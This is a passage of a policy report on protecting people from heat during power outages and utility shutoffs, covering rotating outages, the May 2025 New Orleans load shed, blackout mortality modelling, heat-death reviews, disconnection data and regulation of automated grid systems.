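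A medical customer on an ordinary circuit usually loses power like everyone else because the switch controls the whole feeder. If 1% of homes have a vital medical device, a lower share than in the German survey, a feeder serving 1,000 homes has about ten such homes. The chance that it has none is about one in 23,000, so exempting every feeder with a medical customer would leave almost no feeders for rotating outages.

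With remote meters, a utility could instead leave the feeder on and disconnect most homes individually, sparing those on its medical register. But it would have to send thousands of commands in minutes and then reverse them. If reconnection failed as often as it did at the Tennessee cooperative, about 1,300 of 25,000 homes would stay off until staff intervened. The method would also fail to protect vulnerable people who are not on the register. Utilities should test it in mild weather before relying on it in a heat wave.

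The length of each turn without power matters as much as the order. With the power out and appliances giving off less heat, the light example home would warm from 24°C to 26.9°C in an hour on a 38°C day. It would reach Health Canada's critical threshold of 31°C in just under three hours, and the heavy home would reach it in about eleven and a half. Heat builds up over frequent turns because the air conditioner needs time to cool the home again. If the light home lost power for one hour in three, it would reach 28.5°C by the end of its second turn. Even a short turn immediately stops an oxygen machine that has no battery.

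### New Orleans, May 2025

On May 25, 2025, Louisiana's procedure failed because operators had too little time. Enough electricity was available elsewhere, but the region could not bring it in. According to MISO's *May 25 Transmission Load Shed Event* (2025), a tornado had damaged a major transmission line in March, eight generating units were unexpectedly out of service, and four more were down for planned maintenance. The grid operator feared that losing one more line could start a chain of failures, and its rules required a fix within 30 minutes.

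Entergy gives the sequence:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:56 p.m. | The grid operator still expects a plan to reroute power to solve the problem |
| 4:20 p.m. | It orders the utility to cut 500 megawatts "in the Slidell and New Orleans areas" |
| 4:25 p.m. | The utility learns that the rerouting plan will not work |
| 4:33 p.m. | Staff begin disconnecting feeders by hand, sparing priority customers |
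| 4:39 p.m. | They have cut only 75 megawatts, so transmission staff take over and open larger lines |
| 4:53 p.m. | The immediate danger passes |
| 6:03 p.m. | Staff begin restoring power |
| 10:41 p.m. | The last customers have power again |

The rotation software had fewer than 500 megawatts of circuits available to cut, and the order didn't specify which equipment to use. The transmission staff chose lines by how much each would relieve the overload, how many megawatts it carried, and whether opening it would make matters worse. None of these criteria involved who lived in the areas the lines served, and the ranking of critical customers existed only for the smaller feeders.

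About 100,500 customers in four parishes lost power, according to the Louisiana House of Representatives' *House Resolution No. 257* (2025). Some waited hours for power to return instead of taking turns with other customers. Nobody warned them, although the companies had known for at least 48 hours that the grid was under strain, according to Axios' *Entergy, grid operator promise earlier warnings after Memorial Day weekend outages* (2025). The utility's outage map and app then slowed under heavy traffic. State regulator Eric Skrmetta complained that industrial users should have lost power first, BIZ Magazine reports.

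Entergy concludes that its staff acted reasonably and blames the vague order and short notice. The company is judging itself, but an uncontrolled collapse could have cut off far more people for longer. The failure was mostly in preparation. Before the summer, a utility can rank its large lines by the people they serve, and it can warn medical customers whenever the grid is strained, even if no outage follows. Entergy now plans to call on interruptible customers when it forecasts tight conditions. Its report measures the outage in megawatts and minutes and does not count illnesses or deaths.

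### A long blackout in three cities

The health case for controlled outages depends on how harmful an uncontrolled outage would be. *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk* (Stone, Gronlund and colleagues, 2023) simulated a five-day heat wave in Atlanta, Detroit and Phoenix, with and without a blackout. In the blackout, each city lost all power for 48 hours, and homes then regained it gradually over the next 72.

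The model combined neighborhood weather, typical buildings and a synthetic population with realistic ages, incomes and daily routines. It then estimated the temperature each simulated person experienced hour by hour.

| | Atlanta | Detroit | Phoenix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor range | 25–36°C | 22–35°C | 32–45°C |
| Homes with central air conditioning | 94% | 53% | 99% |
| Average temperature experienced, power on | 25.9°C | 25.3°C | 26.3°C |
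| Average temperature experienced, blackout | 28.1°C | 26.9°C | 32.7°C |
| Heat deaths, power on | 2 | 107 | 19 |
| Heat deaths, blackout | 6 | 221 | About 13,250 |
| Emergency visits, power on | 76 | Not estimated | 260 |
| Emergency visits, blackout | About 12,540 | Not estimated | About 816,570 |

Detroit has the most deaths when the power stays on because many homes lack air conditioning. A blackout would do the most harm in Phoenix, where nearly everyone depends on air conditioning and there are fewer than 3,000 emergency-department beds. The study also tested highly reflective roofs, which reduced blackout deaths in Phoenix by 66%.

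The model assumes that everyone stays home during the blackout instead of evacuating or going to a cooling center with a generator, which makes its results too high. The results could also be too low in other ways, because the model takes its health risks from periods when hospitals had power.

The conversion from indoor heat to deaths is the weakest step. Existing risk estimates use outdoor temperatures, so Stone and colleagues turned each person's exposure into an equivalent outdoor temperature. They used a relationship fitted to days when the power was on:

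exposure = β₀ + β₁ × personal characteristics + β₂ × outdoor temperature

The equivalent outdoor temperature rise is the indoor rise divided by β₂, the indoor change for each degree of outdoor change. In an air-conditioned city, indoor temperatures barely follow the weather, so β₂ is small and dividing by it magnifies any indoor rise. If β₂ were 0.1, Phoenix's average indoor increase of 6.4°C would convert to an extra 64°C outdoors.

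The Phoenix result suggests that something like this happened. It amounts to 917 deaths per 100,000 people in five days, when perhaps 10 would be normal. The study's risk estimate for Phoenix rises about 5.5% per degree, so if everyone's risk rose equally, it would take more than 80°C of extra heat to multiply deaths that much. The researchers also had to cap some people's risk at 100%. They point out that 1.6% of Phoenix's homeless population died of heat in 2021, but that was over a whole warm season.

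The exact death toll is therefore unreliable, but two days without cooling at those temperatures would clearly be a disaster. The simulation provides little evidence about the effects of a one-hour rotating outage. It mainly supports cutting power to some homes briefly, and early enough to keep a whole city from losing power for days.

### Minimizing harm instead of lost electricity

A utility that has to cut some homes can still choose which ones to protect from the most heat. An optimizer that minimizes lost megawatt-hours treats two districts with equal demand as interchangeable. One that minimizes health harm could solve this problem instead:

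minimize: sum over districts d and time steps k of n_d × max(0, T_d,k − 26) × Δt

subject to: sum over districts of L_d × x_d,k ≥ S_k

Here n_d is the number of people at high risk in a district and T_d,k is their indoor temperature from the warming equation. L_d is the district's demand, S_k is the shortfall, and x_d,k is 1 if the district's power is off and 0 if it is on. The result is the total degree-hours above 26°C across the people at high risk.

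Suppose the utility must cut 20 megawatts for four hours on a 38°C day. Districts A and B each use 20 megawatts and have 1,000 people at high risk. Homes in A are like the light example home, and homes in B are like the heavy one.

| Plan | Electricity cut | Person-degree-hours above 26°C in the four hours | Hottest homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A off throughout | 80 MWh | 12,600 | 32.8°C |
| A and B alternate each hour, starting with A | 80 MWh | 4,800 | 28.8°C |
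| A off for one hour, then B for three | 80 MWh | 1,000 | 26.9°C |
| B off throughout | 80 MWh | 600 | 26.9°C |

The four plans are identical when measured only by electricity, but the first causes about 21 times as much exposure as the last. This example illustrates a possible method, which no trial has shown to save lives. Degree-hours also don't capture the danger to someone whose breathing machine stops, so a real version would need a separate penalty for each hour that people who rely on powered devices go without electricity.

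#### Objections on fairness

Residents of B would object that they lose power every time because they live in solid buildings. Their objection is fair, since an outage also spoils food, stops elevators and closes businesses. The utility can limit how long any district goes without power and count past outages when it plans the next one. In the example, cutting A's power for the first hour adds only 400 person-degree-hours compared with the lowest-harm plan, and still causes far less exposure than alternating between the districts.

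Poor data could produce a worse injustice. If the utility estimated n_d from its medical register, a district where few people had heard of the register would look healthy and lose power more often. Census data on age and housing would be better because people don't have to apply to be counted. Even with census data, B may include a top-floor apartment that heats up as fast as any home in A.

Outages of equal length expose people in lightweight buildings to far more heat, though they are easier to explain and check and may seem fairer. The present system is also unequal, because a healthy household on the same feeder as a hospital may never lose power. A reasonable compromise is to keep the rotation, give the hottest districts shorter outages and publish the rule beforehand.

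### Batteries for people who cannot wait

A battery can keep one home powered when the utility has to cut its circuit. Xcel offers Colorado customers up to $10,000 toward one, according to CU Denver's *When the Power Goes Out, Time Runs Out* (2026). To qualify, customers must be in the company's medical certification program and live in an area of high wildfire risk, because the rebate is meant for power cuts made to prevent fires. An oxygen user in a hot city apartment outside those areas is not eligible. The program began with whole-home batteries, with portable ones due to follow by August 2026.

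The battery size needed depends on whether it has to run cooling as well. Over six hours, about the longest anyone waited in New Orleans, an oxygen machine drawing 0.3 kilowatts uses 1.8 kilowatt-hours. A 0.7-kilowatt air conditioner for one room adds 4.2 kilowatt-hours. The 3-kilowatt unit in the example home would need 18 kilowatt-hours, more than many home batteries hold, so cooling a single room is the practical aim for most frail people. The battery must also be full when the outage starts, so an aggregator should not drain it during a peak event earlier that day.

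### Cutting data centers first

A data center can use as much electricity as a town. Switching off 100 megawatts of computing reduces demand as much as cutting power to about 33,000 homes using 3 kilowatts each, and leaves home cooling running.

Texas Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, requires data centers and other large, non-critical users to accept cuts during compulsory outages, according to Utility Dive. It also created a voluntary program that can pay users of 75 megawatts or more to reduce demand or switch to backup generators. The compulsory cuts apply to customers that take power at transmission voltage and connected after December 31, 2025, according to Butler Snow's *Texas legislature adopts new law regarding large load interconnection and operation*. Data centers that were already running are exempt.

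The first test case came in July 2026, when regulators let a data center connect beside a wind farm. Their order requires the data center to cut its power use quickly in grid emergencies and limits its participation in demand response programs (Wilden, 2026, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*). The size of the paired generator does not limit how large a cut regulators can require, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*. If the data center used 200 megawatts next to a 150-megawatt generator, regulators could require a cut of more than 150 megawatts.

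The rules were still changing in late 2026. In July, Texas's regulator and grid operator asked for more authority over data centers after the governor told them to regulate the industry further (Weber, 2026, *Texas energy agencies want more authority over data centers*). In September, the regulator adopted rules for connecting new data centers, but dropped a non-refundable fee it had proposed in March and extended some deadlines (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

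Cutting power to data centers first is a good rule in a general shortage, provided that hospitals and emergency services do not depend on their computers. It helps less when the problem is an overloaded transmission line. In New Orleans, switching off a data center on the far side of the bottleneck would not have kept any air conditioners running.

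## Checking afterwards whether people were harmed

Utilities' reviews of thermostat events usually measure power and not illness, as Entergy's report on the New Orleans outage did. To audit heat safety, auditors have to find the homes that became too hot, establish whether a company's decision contributed, and check what happened to the people inside.

### What to record in each home

| Record | Detail needed | Problem it can reveal |
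|---|---|---|
| Indoor temperature | A reading every 15 minutes, from before pre-cooling until the home returns to its usual setting | A room that stays hot long after the event |
| Degree-hours above the limit | Totals for the event, the following night and the summer, with time above 31°C (88°F) listed separately | Repeated exposure, or a short but dangerous peak |
| Overrides | Every attempt, including those the system refused, and the time when the room began to cool | A lockout, or an override that restored no cooling |
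| Complaints | The time, any symptoms, the temperature the resident reported and the company's response | A hot bedroom that the thermostat did not detect |
| Silent devices | The last reading, and whether the electricity meter still responded | A power loss or broken equipment |

The audit also needs the same readings from a similar hot day without an event. A top-floor apartment that reaches 29°C during an event might have reached 28.5°C anyway, in which case the event added only half a degree. The apartment is still too hot, but fixing that requires better cooling as well as a shorter event.

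These records can show when a home is empty, so an independent auditor should store them under codes instead of names. A separate list can link codes to addresses when someone has to check on a resident.

### Why averages miss the worst cases

Suppose 9,950 of a program's 10,000 homes stay at or below 26°C during an event, while the other 50 spend four hours at 33°C (91°F). Each of the 50 accumulates 28 degree-hours above the 26°C limit, but the average across all homes is only 0.14. Even the 99th percentile is zero, because the hot homes make up half a percent of the program.

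A satisfaction survey would probably miss them too. If the utility surveyed 200 homes at random, there would be a 37% chance that the sample included none of the 50. People who are confused, in hospital or dead do not return surveys, so the real chance of missing them is higher.

Thermostats that go offline can hide more of the harm. If 20 of the 50 hot homes had offline thermostats and the utility excluded them, the audit would find only 30. It is safer to count every home with an offline thermostat as a possible breach until someone confirms that it was cool. The published results should give the highest temperature, the number of homes above each limit and an explanation for every home above 31°C. In Colorado, reports of 88°F homes came from customers' complaints, which are a poor substitute for a systematic search.

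### British Columbia's inquiry

A death review starts with the people who died and traces what led to their deaths. From June 25 to July 1, 2021, a heat dome brought record temperatures to British Columbia. Coroners investigated the deaths and attributed 619 to heat. The chief coroner convened an expert panel in April 2022, which reported two months later, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Review of cooling devices as medical equipment for vulnerable populations* (2023). Hospitals also recorded 1,090 more heat-sensitive emergency visits than expected.

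Ninety-eight percent of the victims died inside a residence. Global News reports that only 46 of the 619 had air conditioning and that fans were in use in 24% of the homes. The panel called high indoor temperature the primary cause of injury and death, because homes stayed hot overnight after the air outside had cooled.

Measuring how well air conditioning protects people requires comparing how many victims had it with how many similar survivors did. If 30% of comparable homes had air conditioning, the risk of death with it was about a fifth of the risk without it. If only 10% did, the risk was about 70% as high. A utility's audit needs the same comparison between people who were harmed and similar people who were not.

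Reviewers can also check whether protection lists include the right people. CHF BC's *2021 Heat Dome Report* (2022) notes that heat deaths were more common among people on certain chronic-disease registries, including the one for schizophrenia. A register of people who rely on powered medical equipment would miss most of them.

The panel found a delay between the federal heat alerts and the response of public agencies. It called for a coordinated alert system, support for vulnerable people and longer-term prevention (Government of British Columbia, 2022). According to The Tyee's *One Year After Heat Dome* (2022), critics objected that the panel overemphasized communication and wellness checks and did not secure funding for measures such as air conditioning. The critics have a good case, because a warning does little for someone who cannot cool their home or leave it.

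### What Maricopa County records about cooling

Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, has tracked heat deaths every year since 2006. Its health department combines death certificates with the medical examiner's notes from the scene. The *2022 Heat Deaths Report* (Calendo, 2023) counted 425 heat deaths in 2022. Of these, 86 happened indoors, all in uncooled places.

| What investigators found | Indoor deaths, 2022 |
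|---|---|
| Air conditioner broken or not working properly | 51 |
| Air conditioner working but turned off | 10 |
| Air conditioner present but no electricity | 3 |
| Air conditioner present, reason for lack of cooling unknown | 1 |
| No air conditioner | 15 |
| Unknown whether there was one | 6 |

Broken equipment was therefore far more common than a lack of electricity, and the same was true of later deaths. Hoodline's *Maricopa County sees decline in heat-related deaths despite record hot summer* (2025) reports that 88% of indoor deaths in 2024 occurred in homes with an air conditioner, and 70% of those units did not work. InMaricopa's *5 Maricopa residents have died from heat-related causes this summer* reports that cooling was broken or inadequate in 11 of 19 indoor deaths in one year in neighboring Pinal County. These findings support repair programs and alarms for failed air conditioners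 as well as limits on shutoffs.

The categories cannot show how many deaths followed a utility's decision. "No electricity" could mean a shutoff for debt, a local outage or a home that never had service. Someone may have turned off a working air conditioner because of cost, habit or dementia. The Arizona Republic's *Broken AC is killing Arizonans in their homes* (2025) found at least 270 deaths at home since 2020 in which cooling had failed or was off, but that total also combines different causes. The MAP AZ Dashboard's *Heat Related Deaths White Paper* (2024) suggests, as a likely explanation, that high housing costs left many people unable to afford repairs, replacement units or electricity bills.

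A thermostat event would be even harder to detect. Investigators note whether the air conditioner is running when they inspect the home, but by then the event may have ended and the room may be cool again. They would need the thermostat's log from the hours before the death. For each indoor death, the medical examiner could ask the utility whether the home had power, when it had last been disconnected, and whether any program had changed its cooling in the previous week.

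The extra work would be modest. Qasmieh reports in *Heat-Related Mortality Surveillance* that county staff spent 412 hours reviewing 1,235 heat deaths from 2023 and 2024, or about 20 minutes each. The medical examiner's newer electronic fields agreed with the manual review on substance use in 88% of cases, but Qasmieh could not compare the entries on air conditioners because the two systems collected that information differently. Shared definitions would probably improve the audit more than extra staff.

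#### Late and incomplete counts

Death reviews are slow. *Valley heat deaths could match record 2023 numbers, Maricopa County data shows* (Archer, 2026) reported that by late September 2026 the county had confirmed 230 heat deaths and was still investigating 567. An audit at that point would have had a final answer for fewer than a third of the cases. By November 12 the confirmed total was 486, including at least 149 people who died inside homes, according to *Maricopa County Heat Deaths Hit Home* (2026) from Focal News, a small local outlet.

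The total also depends on how a heat death is defined. Maricopa includes deaths in which heat was only a contributing factor, while most places count only those in which it was part of the direct cause. Maricopa's 2022 total would have been 240 instead of 425 under the narrower definition. Even the broader count probably misses some deaths, as official counts generally do, according to Arizona State University's Health Observatory.

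Annual death totals are a poor test of any one safeguard. Maricopa County recorded 645 heat deaths in 2023, 608 in 2024 and 430 in 2025, according to KGUN 9's *Maricopa County heat deaths surge past 2025's pace*. *Heat-related deaths in Phoenix rise, after two years of decline* (Davis-Young, 2026) reported twice as many deaths by October 1, 2026, as by the same date a year earlier. A safeguard that a utility introduced in 2025 could have appeared to work that year and to fail the next, even if it had no effect in either. Weather, homelessness and drug use all affect these totals, and four-fifths of the deaths in 2022 occurred outdoors.

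### Shutoff counts as a public audit

Shutoff figures are available sooner than death reviews and cover many more homes. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *2024 Residential Utility Disconnections Report* gave the first federal count on April 14, 2026. In 2024, electric utilities sent 94.9 million final notices, disconnected homes 13.4 million times and reconnected them 11.4 million times. Even in July, the month with the fewest disconnections, there were 967,012.

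The gap of two million between disconnections and reconnections needs investigating. Some people moved out, some restored service under another name, and others reconnected the following January. Some may have stayed in their homes without power. The national totals don't show how many people were in each group, so an auditor would need to know how long each shutoff lasted and whether anyone still lived in the home.

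According to the Energy and Policy Institute, the April report gave shutoff figures by state, and a breakdown by utility followed. Texas Observer's *What the Data Says About Electricity Shutoffs During Sweltering Texas Summers* dates the breakdown itself to April. The breakdown was the first federal count that let the public compare individual utilities. The Energy and Policy Institute's *Thirteen million electric shutoffs as industry posts record profits* counts 22 states that do not require utilities to report household shutoffs, and the breakdown matters most there.

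Texas had more than 3 million disconnections in 2024, the most of any state. Even with the new data, people outside the industry can't see which retailers ordered most of them, because the survey lists the wires company that carried out the order. CenterPoint, which serves Houston, left its July figure blank. It averaged about 87,000 disconnections in each of the other 11 months, so tens of thousands of summer shutoffs could be missing from the data. Another large company, AEP Texas, did not report.

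Analysts can also get different results from the same survey. Texas Observer calculates a national rate of 9.1 disconnections per 100 accounts for investor-owned utilities, while the Energy and Policy Institute's figure is 6.3. They probably cleaned or averaged the data differently. Anyone who uses these rates to rank companies should publish the method.

More recent figures cover only ten states and Washington, D.C. *Utilities Cut Power to Over 173,000 Homes During America's Hottest July* (Lapointe, 2026) reports that utilities there disconnected 173,598 households in July 2026, the hottest month on record in the contiguous United States. This was 14% more than in July 2025 and 28% more than in July 2024. An association of state energy-assistance directors collected the data. The 28% increase implies about 136,000 disconnections in the same places in July 2024, about a seventh of that month's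 national total.

At least five of the ten states, including New York and Illinois, had rules against shutoffs in hot weather. The July total shows that many people can still be left without power in a very hot month in a state with such a rule. Companies may not have broken the rules, because they could have disconnected people on cooler days.

### Texas utilities outside the heat rule

Texas bars electricity retailers from disconnecting customers in a county that is under a heat advisory or was under one on either of the two previous days. City-owned utilities and cooperatives are exempt, so they might show what companies do without a rule. The Texas Observer compared their average monthly shutoff rates in July and August 2024 with those from March to May.

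| City-owned utility | Change from spring to midsummer |
|---|---|
| Georgetown | −98% |
| CPS Energy, San Antonio | −94% |
| Austin Energy | −61% |
| Denton | −58% |
| Garland | −17% |
| Greenville | −4% |
| Bryan | +14% |
| Castroville | +62% |

Georgetown's rate fell from 1.44 to 0.03 disconnections per 100 accounts. Castroville's utility has only about 1,285 accounts, so its July rate, despite the sharp increase, amounts to about 50 disconnections.

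Across the state's city-owned utilities, final notices rose by about 10% while disconnections fell by 66%. This is evidence against the simple explanation for the falls, that mild spring weather had kept bills low and left fewer people far enough behind to lose service in summer. CPS Energy sent 33,000 notices in July but disconnected customers only 404 times. Its own written policy bars disconnections during a heat advisory and for two days afterward, which is close to the state rule it doesn't have to follow.

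The comparison shows that a utility can cut summer shutoffs sharply without a state rule, and that protection is very uneven when each utility decides for itself. It does not measure what the state rule achieves, because every utility in the table is exempt. The fall in Georgetown's shutoffs is therefore no evidence that rules are useless. A rule might not have prevented the rise in Bryan's shutoffs either, because Bryan could have made all of them on days without an advisory, when the rule would have allowed them.

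A better test would use daily shutoffs by zip code. Researchers could compare advisory days with similar days just below the advisory threshold, at both covered and exempt utilities. If shutoffs fell much more at the covered utilities on advisory days, the rule would be the likely reason. The researchers would need several summers of data and would have to know which retailer ordered each shutoff. A 2025 Texas bill would have required utilities to report shutoffs and the regulator to update the figures weekly in summer, but it never received a hearing. Nevada has passed a law requiring quarterly reports that include monthly totals and zip codes.

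The totals should also cover autumn, because an audit that ended in September would count delayed shutoffs as prevented. Disconnections by Texas's city-owned utilities equaled 7.7% of their final notices in August but 31.2% in October. Sanya Carley, who co-directs a research group that tracks shutoffs, attributes autumn peaks to debts that households build up while protections are in force.

### California's missing health measure

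California's new heat rule requires the companies to report only on its financial effects. Starting 12 months after they adopt the new heat index, they must report each year for three years on how the trigger affects unpaid bills. The first report must also include the cost of the change. Nothing requires them to report illnesses, deaths or the number of homes without power when a heat wave begins.

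Environmental and community groups asked for a formal evaluation of the new protections. The California Public Utilities Commission replied that the reports on unpaid bills would provide enough information and that it could consider an evaluation in a later proceeding. The Commission wrote on the cover page of its resolution, "There are no safety considerations associated with this resolution," although the rule exists to protect people from heat.

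This makes any later review lopsided. If unpaid bills rise by $10 million, the companies can show the commission that figure, but supporters of the rule will have no estimate of the harm it prevented. The commission could correct this by having the companies send disconnection dates and addresses to a state health agency, which could match them with hospital and death records and publish only the totals.

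### Do shutoff bans prevent illness?

The closest evidence comes from the pandemic rather than heat waves. In *Housing Precarity & the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Jowers, Timmins and colleagues (2021) compared American counties with and without bans on utility shutoffs. They estimated that the bans reduced COVID-19 infections by 4.4% and deaths by 7.4%.

The study is weak support for a heat rule. A shutoff can spread an infection by forcing people to move in with relatives, which has little to do with overheating. Places that banned shutoffs may also have taken other precautions, and a statistical model can only partly separate the effects of the ban from the effects of those precautions. The study does suggest that losing utility service can affect health in ways that a count of heatstroke cases would miss.

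There is no comparable estimate of how many heat deaths a shutoff ban prevents. The evidence on air conditioning and cases such as Katherine Korman's make it very likely that bans prevent some deaths, but they can't show whether a ban triggered at 90°F prevents many more deaths than one triggered at 100°F.

### What the law requires of automated systems

In Europe, some of this record-keeping may become a legal duty. The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the electricity supply. Its maker must design it to log events automatically and to let people supervise, override and stop it. The company using it must keep the logs for at least six months and assign trained staff to oversee the system. If the system causes a death, the maker must tell the authorities within ten days of learning about it.

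Requiring companies to keep logs for only six months is too short for a death review. Maricopa County released its final report on 2024 heat deaths in June 2025 (Maricopa County Department of Public Health, 2025). A company could lawfully delete its July logs the following January, months before investigators finished. Utilities should keep heat-event logs for at least two years, and longer for any home under investigation.

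The Act probably does not cover most systems that control home cooling today, because it is not meant for software that only follows rules people have written, such as a fixed thermostat schedule. A learned controller is a harder case, because its purpose is to save power but its failure could endanger someone. The Act also exempts electricity-supply systems from two useful duties: assessing the effect on people's rights before use, and explaining individual decisions to those affected. AI that judges creditworthiness falls into a different high-risk category, which does not have those exemptions and might include software that ranks debtors for shutoff.

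Under the Act's original text, these high-risk duties apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027, at the latest for uses such as electricity supply. A company should check the current consolidated text before relying on either date.

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, can apply even to software that follows simple rules. It restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, and a fully automatic shutoff would probably qualify. Where the law allows such a decision, the customer can generally ask for a person to review it. A review that takes days would come too late for someone in a dangerously hot home, so the power should stay on until the review is finished.

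In the United States, such duties come mainly from utility regulators and can leave out indoor temperatures, as Texas's reporting rule for demand response does.

### A trial that could settle the question

Automatic reconnection would be a good safeguard to test, because losing all power is far more dangerous than a raised setpoint and the effect should be easier to detect. When a heat trigger begins, the utility would restore power to every occupied home it had disconnected for debt, and leave it on until the heat ended. A regulator could introduce this in stages:

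1. Draw lots among zip codes. Half start automatic reconnection in the first summer, and the rest start after the second.
2. Keep every existing shutoff ban in both halves, and reconnect anyone who asks during the heat.
3. At the start of each hot spell, list every home without power because of debt.
4. Have a health agency count emergency visits for any cause among the people on that list over the next three days.
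5. Compare the two halves, including homes where a reconnection command failed.

Drawing lots makes it unlikely that wealth, age or housing quality differs much between the two halves. Counting all emergency visits avoids relying on doctors to recognize heat as the cause. If the comparison includes failed reconnections, it tests the safeguard as it would work in practice.

The trial would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the usual approximation is:

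person-days in each half = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ is the daily chance of an emergency visit without the safeguard, and p₂ is the chance with it. If reconnection lowers the daily rate by a fifth, from 1.2 to 0.96 visits per 1,000 people, each half needs about 294,000 person-days. Over three days, that is about 98,000 people, or 39,000 homes of 2.5 people each.

Texas disconnects about 8,200 homes a day. If a typical shutoff lasts two days, about 16,000 homes are without power at once, or 8,000 in each half of the trial, so the trial would need roughly five hot spells. Two summers would be safer, because neighbors tend to have similar health and housing, so each home adds less information. Deaths are so much rarer than serious illness that detecting a one-fifth fall in them would take about 48 times as many person-days. The trial could therefore show whether reconnection prevents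 serious illness, but probably not how many lives it saves.

The main objection is ethical, because half the zip codes would wait for a protection that probably works. They would be no worse off than under most current rules, and an independent board could end the trial as soon as the results were clear. A regulator that is already convinced should reconnect everyone and compare emergency visits on days just above and just below the heat trigger, when the weather is nearly the same but the rule applies only above the trigger. That evidence would be weaker, because the trigger depends on forecasts and some homes reconnected on an earlier hot day would still have power on days below it.

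Either study must also record how many homes regained both power and working cooling. If half the reconnected homes had a broken air conditioner, a finding of no benefit would be stronger evidence that air conditioners needed repair than that reconnection does not help.
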